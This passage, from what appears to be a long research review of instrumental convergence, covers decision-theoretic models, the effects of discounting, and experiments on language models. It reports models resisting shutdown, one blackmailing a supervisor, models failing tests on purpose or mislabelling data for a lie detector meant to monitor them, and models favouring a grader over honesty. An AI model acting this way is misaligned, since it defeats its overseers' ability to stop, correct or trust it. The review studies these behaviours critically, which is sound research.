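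On a different account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. If the goal is to count every grain of sand on a beach, counting one more grain promotes it. Getting extra computers doesn't improve the fit unless the goal includes having them. But on this account, a cleaning machine doesn't promote its goal by charging its battery either, since the room is still just as dirty. Fit alone therefore can't explain why agents prepare for later. Sharadin notes that supporters of this account usually combine it with probability, which again requires comparing the action with alternatives.

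Quantity-sensitive goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, are harder for Sharadin to deal with, because more resources always seem to help. He replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. He also argues that having extreme resources may be useful even if trying to get them is not, because the attempt is more difficult and can fail in worse ways.

Suppose a moderate plan has a 90% chance of getting an agent 100 computers, and an extreme plan has a 10% chance of getting it 10,000. If either plan fails, the agent is left with none. An agent that needs 50 computers for a fixed task should choose the moderate plan. An agent that wants to compute as many digits as possible, and gets the same number from each computer, should choose the extreme plan, which yields 1,000 computers on average instead of 90. If the extreme plan had only a 0.5% chance of success,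 its average would fall to 50 and the moderate plan would be better for both agents.

Sharadin is right that the value of having resources doesn't settle whether an agent will pursue them. But for quantity-sensitive goals, that depends mainly on the agent's chance of succeeding, which could improve as it becomes more capable. The probability of achieving the goal is also a poor measure for these goals, because no number of digits would achieve the goal of calculating as many as possible.

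### What a longer horizon would change

None of these approaches includes a discount rate. Thorstad's three claims don't specify when the agent has to achieve its goals. A longer horizon makes more investments worthwhile, so it supports the claim that many agents would pursue the same means. Whether it also makes catastrophe more likely depends on how the agent counts the harm.

Suppose taking power would bring an agent one extra paperclip a year, and the agent counts disempowering humanity as a one-time loss of 1,000 paperclips. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 a year, the extra paperclips are worth about 100 in total, so the agent leaves people alone. With γ = 0.9999 they are worth about 10,000, so it takes power. But if the agent instead counts a loss of 10 paperclips for every year that people spend without power, the loss also grows with the horizon and is always ten times the gain,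 so the agent leaves people alone however patient it is.

Gallow's model assigns values to whole histories, so it can represent an agent with any horizon. But under the model, we expect every history to be equally good, so we have no reason to expect a particular agent to prefer early rewards. More steps can still change our predictions by giving the agent more choices. With 100 prizes instead of 10, the chance that the agent waits on the first day rises from 90% to 99%.

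Discounting limits this effect. Suppose each prize has an independent random value between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts it by γ for each day of delay:

| Discount factor per day | Chance of waiting with 10 prizes | Chance of waiting with 100 prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 90% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 86% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 64% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 27% |

At γ = 0.9, the extra 90 prizes make almost no difference because they come too late to be worth waiting for. At γ = 0.5, the agent usually takes the first prize, and the bias towards keeping options open has reversed.

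In the dial example, the usefulness of building the motor also depends on the horizon, provided the goal has a pattern. Building it is useless with one step, makes no difference with two, and is always best with three or more. If every plan had its own random value instead, the chance that the best plan began with the motor would be one-third whether the agent had two steps or a thousand.

Tarsney's decision trees are finite, and the agent cares only about the final outcome, so a longer tree adds choices without making later outcomes count for less. The framework could represent discounting by treating the same result at different times as different outcomes. But if we knew that an agent preferred earlier results, we could no longer treat every way of assigning a given set of values to the outcomes as equally likely.

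Knowing the discount rate can still improve predictions. Suppose the hard-to-please agent can take the position worth 0.25 now, or wait for near-absolute power, which is worth 0.99 when it arrives. At γ = 0.99 per step, it would wait up to 136 steps. The easy-to-please agent would not wait even one step, because it can already be sure of a good outcome.

In Sharadin's argument, the horizon is part of the goal. The gum example works partly because the person wants the gum right now. Someone who wanted a stick every day for the next thousand years, at $1 each, would need about $365,000, so $1 would no longer do as well as $1 million. But a longer horizon doesn't improve every attempt to gain resources. If an attempt gives an agent a 20% chance of permanently quadrupling its output and an 80% chance of being destroyed at once, it reduces the agent's expected output by a fifth, however far ahead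 the agent looks.

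## What experiments on trained AI systems show

Today's leading AI systems are language models. Developers train them first to predict huge amounts of text, then with rewards for good answers and finished tasks. Nobody writes a utility function into them, so researchers can only find out through experiments whether they seek survival or resources without being asked to. Researchers usually connect a model to software tools, give it a task or a role, and confront it with a shutdown, a replacement or a shortage.

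A model that resists shutdown may have worked out that staying in operation would help with its task. But it may have misread its instructions, imitated human writing about survival, or played the part that a dramatic scenario seemed to call for. Training could also have rewarded a habit that looks like self-preservation, such as always finishing the task.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad, a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

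Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when they told it that shutdown came before literally everything else.

A model might resist shutdown because it is trying to finish its task, or because it can't tell which of two instructions matters more. In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tested the second explanation on three leading models. The resistance disappeared when they told the models that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when they explained that the models were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

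That last result is hard to explain by a survival instinct, which should have made the models resist more. Instrumental reasoning explains it better, because an agent that only wanted the problems solved could accept a better successor, like the cleaning machine that hands over its battery.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on a much wider range of work. They took recordings of agents doing programming tasks, inserted a request to stop, and observed what the model did next. They gave the models a way to check the request's digital signature, to remove doubt about who was asking. They ran 63,000 tests, which covered 50 tasks from each of three collections, six wordings of the request and ten positions in each recording.

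The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and planted fake stop requests in files that the models read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

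| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

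Without the check, a model may ignore a stop request only because it is cautious about instructions from strangers. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests and all but one of the fake ones, but it always stopped once it could verify a request. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks obedient in the middle column partly because it would obey almost any stop request, genuine or fake.

Doubts about authority don't explain all the failures, since about 61% of those on the real developers' recordings came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was valid. Some models then said that the task came first, or that it was nearly finished. In all three collections, requests that cancelled the task, rather than stopping the agent for some other reason, produced the fewest failures. We would expect this if the models continued in order to finish the task, since a cancelled task leaves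 nothing to finish. An agent that valued its own operation would have had as much reason to resist a cancellation as any other request.

Many failures came with no explanation, including about half of those on SWE-bench Verified. The tests also can't detect an agent that tries to prevent a stop request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would score as fully compliant if it talked its operator out of sending one.

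### When the model has more to lose

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 read fictional company emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison from that study that is relevant to whether the model was role-playing. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it called the situation a test.

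If the model was just acting out a thriller, we might expect more blackmail when it recognised the scenario as fiction. But a model that recognises a test may also behave well because it expects to be graded. The comparison groups runs by what the model happened to write, so it can't establish that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail. The scenario also combines a secret with a deadline, which in fiction usually leads to blackmail.

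Zhang and colleagues wrote or reviewed 142 scenarios in which a simulated person hands an agent a decision about the agent itself, such as whether to report its own fault, pass its work to a replacement or shut down. They ran 15 models from six developers through 6,944 episodes. They counted an episode as self-preservation if the agent did anything, for any reason, to avoid, postpone or undo a decision to shut it down, replace it, restrict it or retrain it. Even a mild protest followed by compliance counted.

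By this standard, the models showed self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all episodes, the person didn't get the outcome they needed.

To find out what drove this, the researchers took 12 scenarios with every pressure set high and lowered one pressure at a time. The largest effect came from threatening the agent with a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion, which cut the share of episodes in which it blocked the outcome from 24% to 12%. Episodes in which it mentioned its own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while those in which it mentioned the task stayed at 12%. Making the work less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the episodes in which it mentioned the task and didn't change those in which it mentioned its own fate.

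Stated reasons can be misleading, so four pairs of scenarios kept the decision the same and changed who or what would bear its cost.

| Decision | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Label examples for training a lie detector | It will monitor the agent: 21% mislabelled | It will monitor another agent or a person: 7% |
| Take a short knowledge test | A high score leads to replacement and deletion: 24% failed on purpose | The score has no such effect: 5% |
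| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds a clinic's only notes: 54% showed self-preservation | It doesn't: 10% |
| Carry out a cost cut | An ordinary tool will go: 64% resisted | The agent will go: 51% |

In the first two pairs, the models acted differently because a change affected them, which is the best evidence here that their behavior involves more than confusion. The other two pairs suggest something other than self-preservation. An agent that keeps its memory for the clinic's sake is protecting the notes, and the agents defended an ordinary tool at least as readily as themselves. Much of what *SurvAIval* defines as self-preservation would be called conscientiousness in an employee.

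Some of the measured delay also depends on how the responses were scored. Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest delay rates, 61%, but in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the person. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the person had delegated the decision, but they accept that handing it back can be reasonable. The simulated person never replied after the handover, so an agent that asked for confirmation ran out of time.

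Role-play is a less likely explanation for these results than for the blackmail. The researchers could read the reasoning of three models, and two of them called almost every episode a test but still showed self-preservation. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%. However, a model could recognize a scenario as a test and play the role it thinks the test requires. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about intent, and note that an agent playing a character with a survival instinct could do real harm once it has tools.

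The two large studies give very different rates for the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed self-preservation in 64% of episodes in *SurvAIval*, but it ignored verifiable stop requests in at most 1.1% of tests in each of Biyani and colleagues' three collections. *SurvAIval* gives the agent a difficult decision with several pressures set high, while Biyani and colleagues tell it to stop. Neither figure measures the model's general tendency to resist, and it isn't clear that such a figure exists.

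They also don't settle how much threats matter. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that agents rarely broke a rule when doing so would help with an ordinary task. Making the forbidden shortcut more useful, or indispensable, increased the rate of violations more than raising the task's stakes or threatening the agent's existence did. We would expect this of an agent that reasons instrumentally, since it should respond to how much a means helps. The study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

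### Holding on to resources

There is less evidence about resources. In *SurvAIval*, the models resisted most often when someone asked them to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69% of episodes. All 15 models resisted in some of these episodes, and 13 resisted at least as often as in any other kind of decision. However, two of the nine kinds of decision had only two scenarios each, and keeping existing resources is very different from gathering more than a task needs.

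Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a small simulated world for language model agents. The agents move around a grid, use energy at every step, and die when it runs out. They can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take what it has. Their instructions describe these rules but set no goal.

In one experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other source. Of eight models, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but didn't change Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

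These percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami infer that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it fell when the model was told it was in a game. But the added sentence could also have led the model to imitate a different kind of text.

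Another reason imitation is a good explanation is that the agents had no task, so survival wasn't a means to any assigned goal. Their instructions mentioned dying and killing, and included a request for their "thoughts and feelings" at every step. Masumori and Ikegami also trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive.

In a second experiment, the agents did have a task, to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. With a safe path, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied. When the path led through poison and the instructions warned that anyone who stepped on it would die soon, all three complied in only a third of trials. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied in both conditions. Agents couldn't tell from the warning whether they would live long enough to reach the treasure. An agent that expected to die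 on the way would also expect to fail the task, so turning back doesn't necessarily mean it put survival first.

Models can readily learn from text to argue for their own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on single questions with answers that defended their continued operation. Asked whether it was alive, the model in one of these answers said that it was not alive biologically, but that shutting it down would lose unfinished work and accumulated context. The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 longer conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and found self-preserving arguments there too. The models had learned to give instrumental reasons for survival without having to work them out from a goal.

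### Whether a longer horizon makes a difference

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the time horizon. To do that, researchers would have to give the same agent the same goal with different end dates, then interrupt it at the same point. For example, they could ask it to earn as much as possible for a shop that will close in a day, a month or ten years, and see whether it resists shutdown more when the closing date is further away. *Instrumental Choices* lists longer horizons as future work. A longer horizon did make blocking the camera more likely in Farquhar and colleagues' grid world, but the researchers varied the horizon by changing how training credited rewards, not by giving the agent different deadlines.

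The position of the stop request in *ShutdownMod* is a poor substitute for time horizon. Biyani and colleagues warn that it measures neither time nor the amount of work done. On SWE-bench Verified, failures to stop rose from 0.3% near the beginning of the recordings to 1.2% near the end. On the real developers' recordings, they stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%. On Terminal-Bench 2, they peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell to 1.9%, partly because Qwen treated early requests as much more suspicious than late ones.

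Even a clean measurement of position would be hard to interpret, because what an agent loses by stopping depends on whether its task produces value at each step or only when finished. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of ruining it, and only finishing counts. The agent has a 36% chance of success at the start and a 95% chance with one step left, so it loses most if stopped just before the last step. An agent that makes one paperclip per step would lose most if stopped at the start. The rise on SWE-bench Verified fits the first kind of task, and more of the models there said they were nearly finished as the end approached. The rise therefore doesn't show that they cared about a longer future.

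Researchers can also ask models directly how they weigh the future. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses the standard tool from economics, a series of choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. Researchers can estimate a discount function from enough of these choices and check whether it stays the same in different contexts.

In experiments so far, models don't seem to have very stable time preferences. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models about $25, $55 or $85 for waiting. A model that discounts the future consistently should choose the later sum more often as the premium grows and less often as the wait lengthens. Most models' fitted choices didn't follow this pattern, and two small models, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, were often less consistent than the Llama models.

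When a model does answer consistently, it may be imitating human behavior. In an example from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but switched to the 20 cents when the earlier sum fell to 16. The three-week delay therefore cut the later reward's value by 15% to 20%, which under exponential discounting would imply an effective horizon of only 14 to 19 weeks. Asked why it had switched, the model described a common human pattern and mentioned hyperbolic discounting.

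These questions concern small sums that the model will never spend. A model could answer them like an impatient person and still work for weeks on a project, or protect something that would only be useful next year. So far, the evidence doesn't connect these answers to how models act over long periods.

### Strategies that training selects

Training can produce a widely useful strategy without any reasoning about the future. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. A model could learn to do what the user wants or what it expects the grader to reward. These look the same whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

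To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences. They then gave both copies a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

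The experiment used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The researchers also ran the same kind of test on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and on conflicts between other authorities, such as users and European law. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later copies sided with the grader more strongly on average, though the increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that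 later copies had just become better at absorbing the documents.

Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. On one question of coding style, the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, while a version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

However, this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect.

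To explain such differences, researchers would need to know which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring these pressures. Variety in training may be one of them. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, an online post, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

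A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model trains for 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that earned reward in that round. Seeking reward works in every environment but starts with a weight of 1. Each environment also has a trick that works only there and starts with a weight of 10,000.

| Number of environments | Final weight of seeking reward | Final weight of each narrow trick |
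|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 10 billion |
| 2 | 1 million | 10 million |
| 4 | 1 million | 320,000 |
| 20 | 1 million | 20,000 |

Seeking reward gets 20 doublings in every row. With 20 environments, each trick gets only one.

This resembles instrumental convergence, because one strategy serves many different tasks, but the mechanism is different. An agent that reasons its way to such a strategy predicts that it will help, so it could adopt one that had never been rewarded, and drop it once it stopped being useful. Selection during training only strengthens behavior that has already been rewarded. The resulting habit may persist where it does no good, and a strategy that training never rewarded, such as resisting shutdown, need not appear. Training that rewards finished tasks could still produce a habit of continuing after a request to stop. To tell the two mechanisms apart, researchers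 would need to put a model in an unfamiliar situation and vary how useful the strategy is.

The two can also occur together. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that treats reward as an end in itself from one that pleases its grader to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding modification. The second model would be reasoning instrumentally, but their measurements can't separate it from the first.

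Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a classic reward-seeker as a system that wants high reward in the current episode. Like BoMAI, it would have no reason to survive beyond the end of that episode. The post also describes a system that wants developers to deploy it, whatever its reward. This second system could have a reason to care about what happens long after training, but it might score just as well as the reward-seeker during training.

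## Whether shared means become shared values

Two agents that collect the same resources may have nothing else in common. Three claims about them are easy to confuse:

- Agents with very different final goals will use the same means.
- Agents will come to value those means for their own sake.
- Agents ought to value those means for their own sake.

The theorems and experiments so far are mostly about use. A separate debate, which began on blogs in the 2000s, is about value.

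### Goal system zero and universal instrumental values

Richard Hollerith proposed goal system zero, two aims for an agent with no more specific purpose. The first was to increase the security and robustness of whatever process carries out goals. Hollerith expected this to involve vast computing power and machines leaving Earth in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light. The second was to improve that process's model of reality, mainly through physics and cosmology.

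A blogger known as Roko made a related proposal, called universal instrumental values, that we should adopt as final goals whatever nearly all agents would pursue as means. Roko thought this would give us a more objective morality than the usual lists of human goods, such as health, knowledge and happiness.

A reader named Carl objected that such agents wouldn't agree about what should happen. Suppose one agent wants as much pleasure as possible and another wants as much suffering as possible. Each wants power for agents like itself and would prefer the other to have none. Roko replied that the claim was about each agent considered in isolation. But then the value they share is "power for me", so each agent prefers a different outcome.

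Eliezer Yudkowsky published a longer criticism in 2008. In it, he describes someone who finds a car useful for getting chocolate, attending dinner parties and making more cars. This person then realises that every intelligent agent will find travel useful, and so starts driving around with no destination.

Yudkowsky called this double-counting. Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to you and driving to the shop uses fuel worth 3. The trip is worth 7 if the shop is open and −3 if it is closed. If you also value driving itself at 5 because it gets you chocolate, the trip to the closed shop seems to be worth 2, so you go.

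A paperclip maximiser can accept that almost every agent wants energy without having any reason to value energy for its own sake. If it has 100 units of energy and each unit makes 10 paperclips, it expects to make 1,000 paperclips. If it rewrote its goal to value stored energy instead, it would make none.

Yudkowsky also thought that Roko had picked appealing examples, such as creativity, when driving fits the definition just as well. A reader added that destroying every agent with different goals might fit it too. Another reader doubted this, because wars use a lot of resources and agents usually have better things to do.

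Roko's proposal is objective in the sense that, once we decide how to weigh the possible agents and how to classify their actions, the question of how many use a given means has a single answer. But the question of how much health there is in a given region also has a single answer. Yudkowsky imagined creatures that care only about sorting pebbles into heaps whose sizes are prime. They reject a heap of 91 for an equally objective reason, which is that 91 is 7 × 13. To care about one of these answers and not the others, an agent must already have a standard. Yudkowsky complained that people tend not to notice their own standard, which he called an invisible framework.

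A later comment accepting most of the criticism is evidently Roko's, since the writer describes the work on universal instrumental values as their own. The writer concedes that being impressed by universal values is itself a preference that someone could reject, and calls the concept of objective morality nonsense. Roko had already said in the discussion that nobody should use such new ideas to write an AI's goals, and that it would be safer to encode the values people already have.

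Yudkowsky's argument shows that the fact that most agents would use something doesn't imply that we ought to value it. It doesn't rule out that agents will come to value their means through some process other than argument.

### Evolution

People want food, play and status for their own sake, though natural selection favoured these desires only because they helped our ancestors to reproduce. Similarly, according to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), studies find that evolved reward functions often reward means as well as ends, because this speeds up learning.

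Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* estimates that a human reproduces roughly 10^11 neural clock cycles after birth, based on about 100 cycles a second for 32 years. A brain that runs on 20 watts can't plan each action by its effect on reproduction that far ahead, so it needs rewards that come sooner.

This suggests that building means into an agent's goals is most useful when the agent has a short horizon. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.00003 of its full value, so the agent will hardly pursue it unless something along the way is also rewarding. An agent that could plan over the whole distance would work out the means for itself and could drop them when they stopped helping.

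Natural selection produced creatures that pursue as ends the things that helped their ancestors reproduce. Selection has no goals, so no agent in this history turned its own means into an end. In environments unlike the ones where these creatures evolved, pursuing those ends doesn't reliably lead to reproduction, as when people eat more sugar than is good for them or have sex with contraception.

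The resulting desires are also more varied than a general desire for power. Cannell argues that curiosity, status-seeking and even fun are largely forms of a drive for power, with sex as the main exception. A commenter on the essay replied that people and animals do things for fun long before they can know that doing so will make them more capable. Evolution may have favoured fun because it led to power, but people want fun for its own sake.

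### Training that rewards the means

Developers often reward progress as well as success, because an agent learns faster that way. Marklund and colleagues use a three-state example to show how badly this can go wrong. The numbers here are chosen for easy arithmetic.

An agent waits at a starting point, with a 1% chance at each step of reaching a stepping stone. The stepping stone has a reward of −1. From there the agent can move to a goal with a reward of 100, after which it returns to the start. A full round takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

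Now suppose training gives the stepping stone a reward of 2, because it leads to the goal. A full round seems to earn 102, or 1 per step, but staying on the stepping stone seems to earn 2 per step, so an agent that maximises its average reward stays there forever. It loses 1 at every step by the true measure, the worst possible result, even though the mistaken reward was only 2% of the reward for the goal.

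Marklund and colleagues prove that even a slight mixture of means and ends has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the chance of reaching the stepping stone is small enough. Their proof is about average reward over an unlimited future. Adding a discount factor to the example changes the result:

| Discount factor per step | Apparent value of staying on the stepping stone | Apparent value of always moving on | Best choice |
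|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 99 | Move on |
| 0.98 | 100 | 146 | Move on |
| 0.99 | 200 | 197 | Stay |
| 0.999 | 2,000 | 1,098 | Stay |

An impatient agent goes for the reward of 100, while a patient one gives more weight to the long wait that follows, so it settles for the small reward it can collect at every step. In this case, the same mistake in training does more harm to an agent with a longer horizon.

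A system that infers what people want by observing their choices can make such mistakes. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to be healthy. Common reward-learning methods treat her choice as evidence of immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and judge them by where they lead, the learned reward equals each state's long-run value plus a constant, given enough data. The system then treats every useful means as good in itself.

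Something like this happened in Montezuma's Revenge, a game about exploring a temple. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there, because finishing the level would have ended the game and its rewards. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It gets rewards when patients resist a compulsion for a minute, and it can't get any more from a patient who has recovered, so it keeps repeating the one-minute exercise.

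Marklund and colleagues' last example is an agent whose developers want it to shut down. If training rewards each step towards shutdown, the agent may keep taking such steps without ever shutting down. They describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. Strictly, though, the agent values the steps and stays on only to take more of them.

These cases don't establish how often training mixes means with ends. The proof of severe harm covers only the three-state example, and an agent stuck on a ladder does no damage. Some evidence also suggests that language models distinguish means from ends. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested models on 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. In one, the starting states had a 70% and a 20% chance of leading to the good outcome. If the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, an agent that values the starting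 states only as means should rate them at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models' preferences fitted this pattern more closely, and the fit disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

These were stated preferences about imaginary situations, so they can't rule out a habit that a model learned in training. The reward-seeking experiments suggest that training can strengthen at least one general strategy, pleasing the grader, but they can't show whether the model values reward for its own sake.

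### Competition between agents

Competition could favour agents that value power for its own sake, because they never divert it to other goals. Cannell expects this pressure to continue among digital minds that compete for resources.

As in the earlier example of the patient and impatient savers, agents that spend less end up with most of the resources. If these agents never spent anything, an observer might conclude that those who value power for its own sake had outcompeted the rest.

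But an agent that wants paperclips can also reinvest everything, if it is patient enough. It would grow as fast as its rivals and make its paperclips after the competition was over. This kind of competition selects for saving, which can come from either a love of power or a very long-term plan to make paperclips. Competition therefore removes impatient goals much more reliably than patient ones.

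Long delays also create a risk that agents will lose their original goal. While the agents are saving, the goal of making paperclips doesn't affect what they do, so competition doesn't eliminate copies that have lost it. If each copying has a 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting the goal, only about 37% of lines of descent will still have it after 10,000 copyings. Agents could avoid this by checking their copies carefully, and they would have a strong reason to, since otherwise they would be saving for nothing.

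### Agents that rewrite their own goals

An agent that can edit its own program could turn a means into an end directly. Whether it would do so depends on how it judges the results. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can replace their utility function at any step. Its example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. The bug lets the program type a command that replaces its utility function with one that scores every situation as 1, the maximum.

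Suppose the program expects to score 0.6 per step by playing well, and would score only 0.1 by the old measure if it stopped trying. At γ = 0.99, its options have these values:

| How the agent judges the future | Keep the old goal | Switch to the new one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have at the time | 60 | 100 | Switch |
| By its present goal, foreseeing the change in its play | 60 | 10 | Keep |
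| By its present goal, without foreseeing the change | 60 | 60 | Indifferent |

Everitt and colleagues call the first kind of agent hedonistic. After the switch, it has nothing left to achieve except, perhaps, staying in operation so that the maximum score continues. They consider this the worst case, because such an agent could be hard to stop. In a milder case, it wouldn't care about being shut down. The agent in the last row might damage its own program by accident, because it values the options equally.

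They prove that an agent of the second kind, which they call realistic, makes only harmless changes to itself. As Yudkowsky argued, a realistic paperclip maximiser would not start to value power for its own sake. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict improvement. The result also covers discounting, so such an agent won't change its goal or its time horizon.

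Keeping a goal fixed can also cause trouble. If the designers specified the goal wrongly, a realistic agent will resist correction. If they intended the agent to keep learning what people want, it may prefer to stop learning and keep the goal it has.

### The timing problem

Realistic agents keep their goals because they judge the future by their present goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require them to. Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish between taking suitable means to one's ends and choosing one's ends for good reasons. Arguments for convergence rely only on the first kind of rationality, which requires an agent to take the necessary means to any goal it has. An agent that abandons its goal doesn't violate this requirement. It has the goal until the change, and afterwards the requirement no longer applies to that goal.

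In a simplified version of one of the paper's examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She works all day, doesn't press the button, and leaves the wall unfinished. According to the paper, she is never irrational, because by the second day she no longer wants a blue wall.

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses. The paper anticipates this objection and answers that someone who abandons a goal doesn't fail at it while they still have it. The critic responds that irrationality consists in not taking the necessary means, whether or not the failure comes later.

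Other readers thought the argument applied only to extremely short-sighted agents. One said the difference was whether an agent scores each future moment by its current goal or by the goal it will have then. Pressing the button is clearly better by Marian's current goal. An agent that used its later goals would, if it could, switch at once to a very easy goal, like the hedonistic chess program.

Southan rejected these descriptions and said the claim was narrow. Keeping a goal is usually useful, but giving it up is not irrational, and the paper doesn't predict what any agent will do. Southan also allowed that an AI system might preserve its goals for other reasons.

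The critics are right about agents with a utility function over outcomes. If Marian's function ranks a blue wall above an unfinished one, that ranking holds regardless of what she wants on the second day, so not pressing scores lower. The paper's conclusion is more plausible for an agent whose goal is only an intention, with no ranking of what happens after the intention lapses. But even an agent free to drop its goal has no special reason to replace it with a desire for power.

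### Empowerment as a stand-in for any goal

Cannell's essay makes the bolder claim that, for patient agents, wanting power is almost the same as wanting anything else. It uses a measure called empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions can transmit to its later observations or, in newer versions, to the later state of the world. If an agent can reliably bring about any of eight states, its empowerment is 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. An agent that can no longer affect anything has 0 bits. In simple simulations, agents that maximise empowerment move to the centres of rooms, use keys and escape from predators.

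Cannell expresses the claim as a limit. Let V(w) be the value of a world state w by the agent's real goal, let P(w) be the agent's power in that state, and let f be a method that turns a total to be maximised into a plan. Then, for a wide class of goals, as γ approaches 1,

f(Σ γ^t P(w_t)) ≈ f(Σ γ^t V(w_t)).

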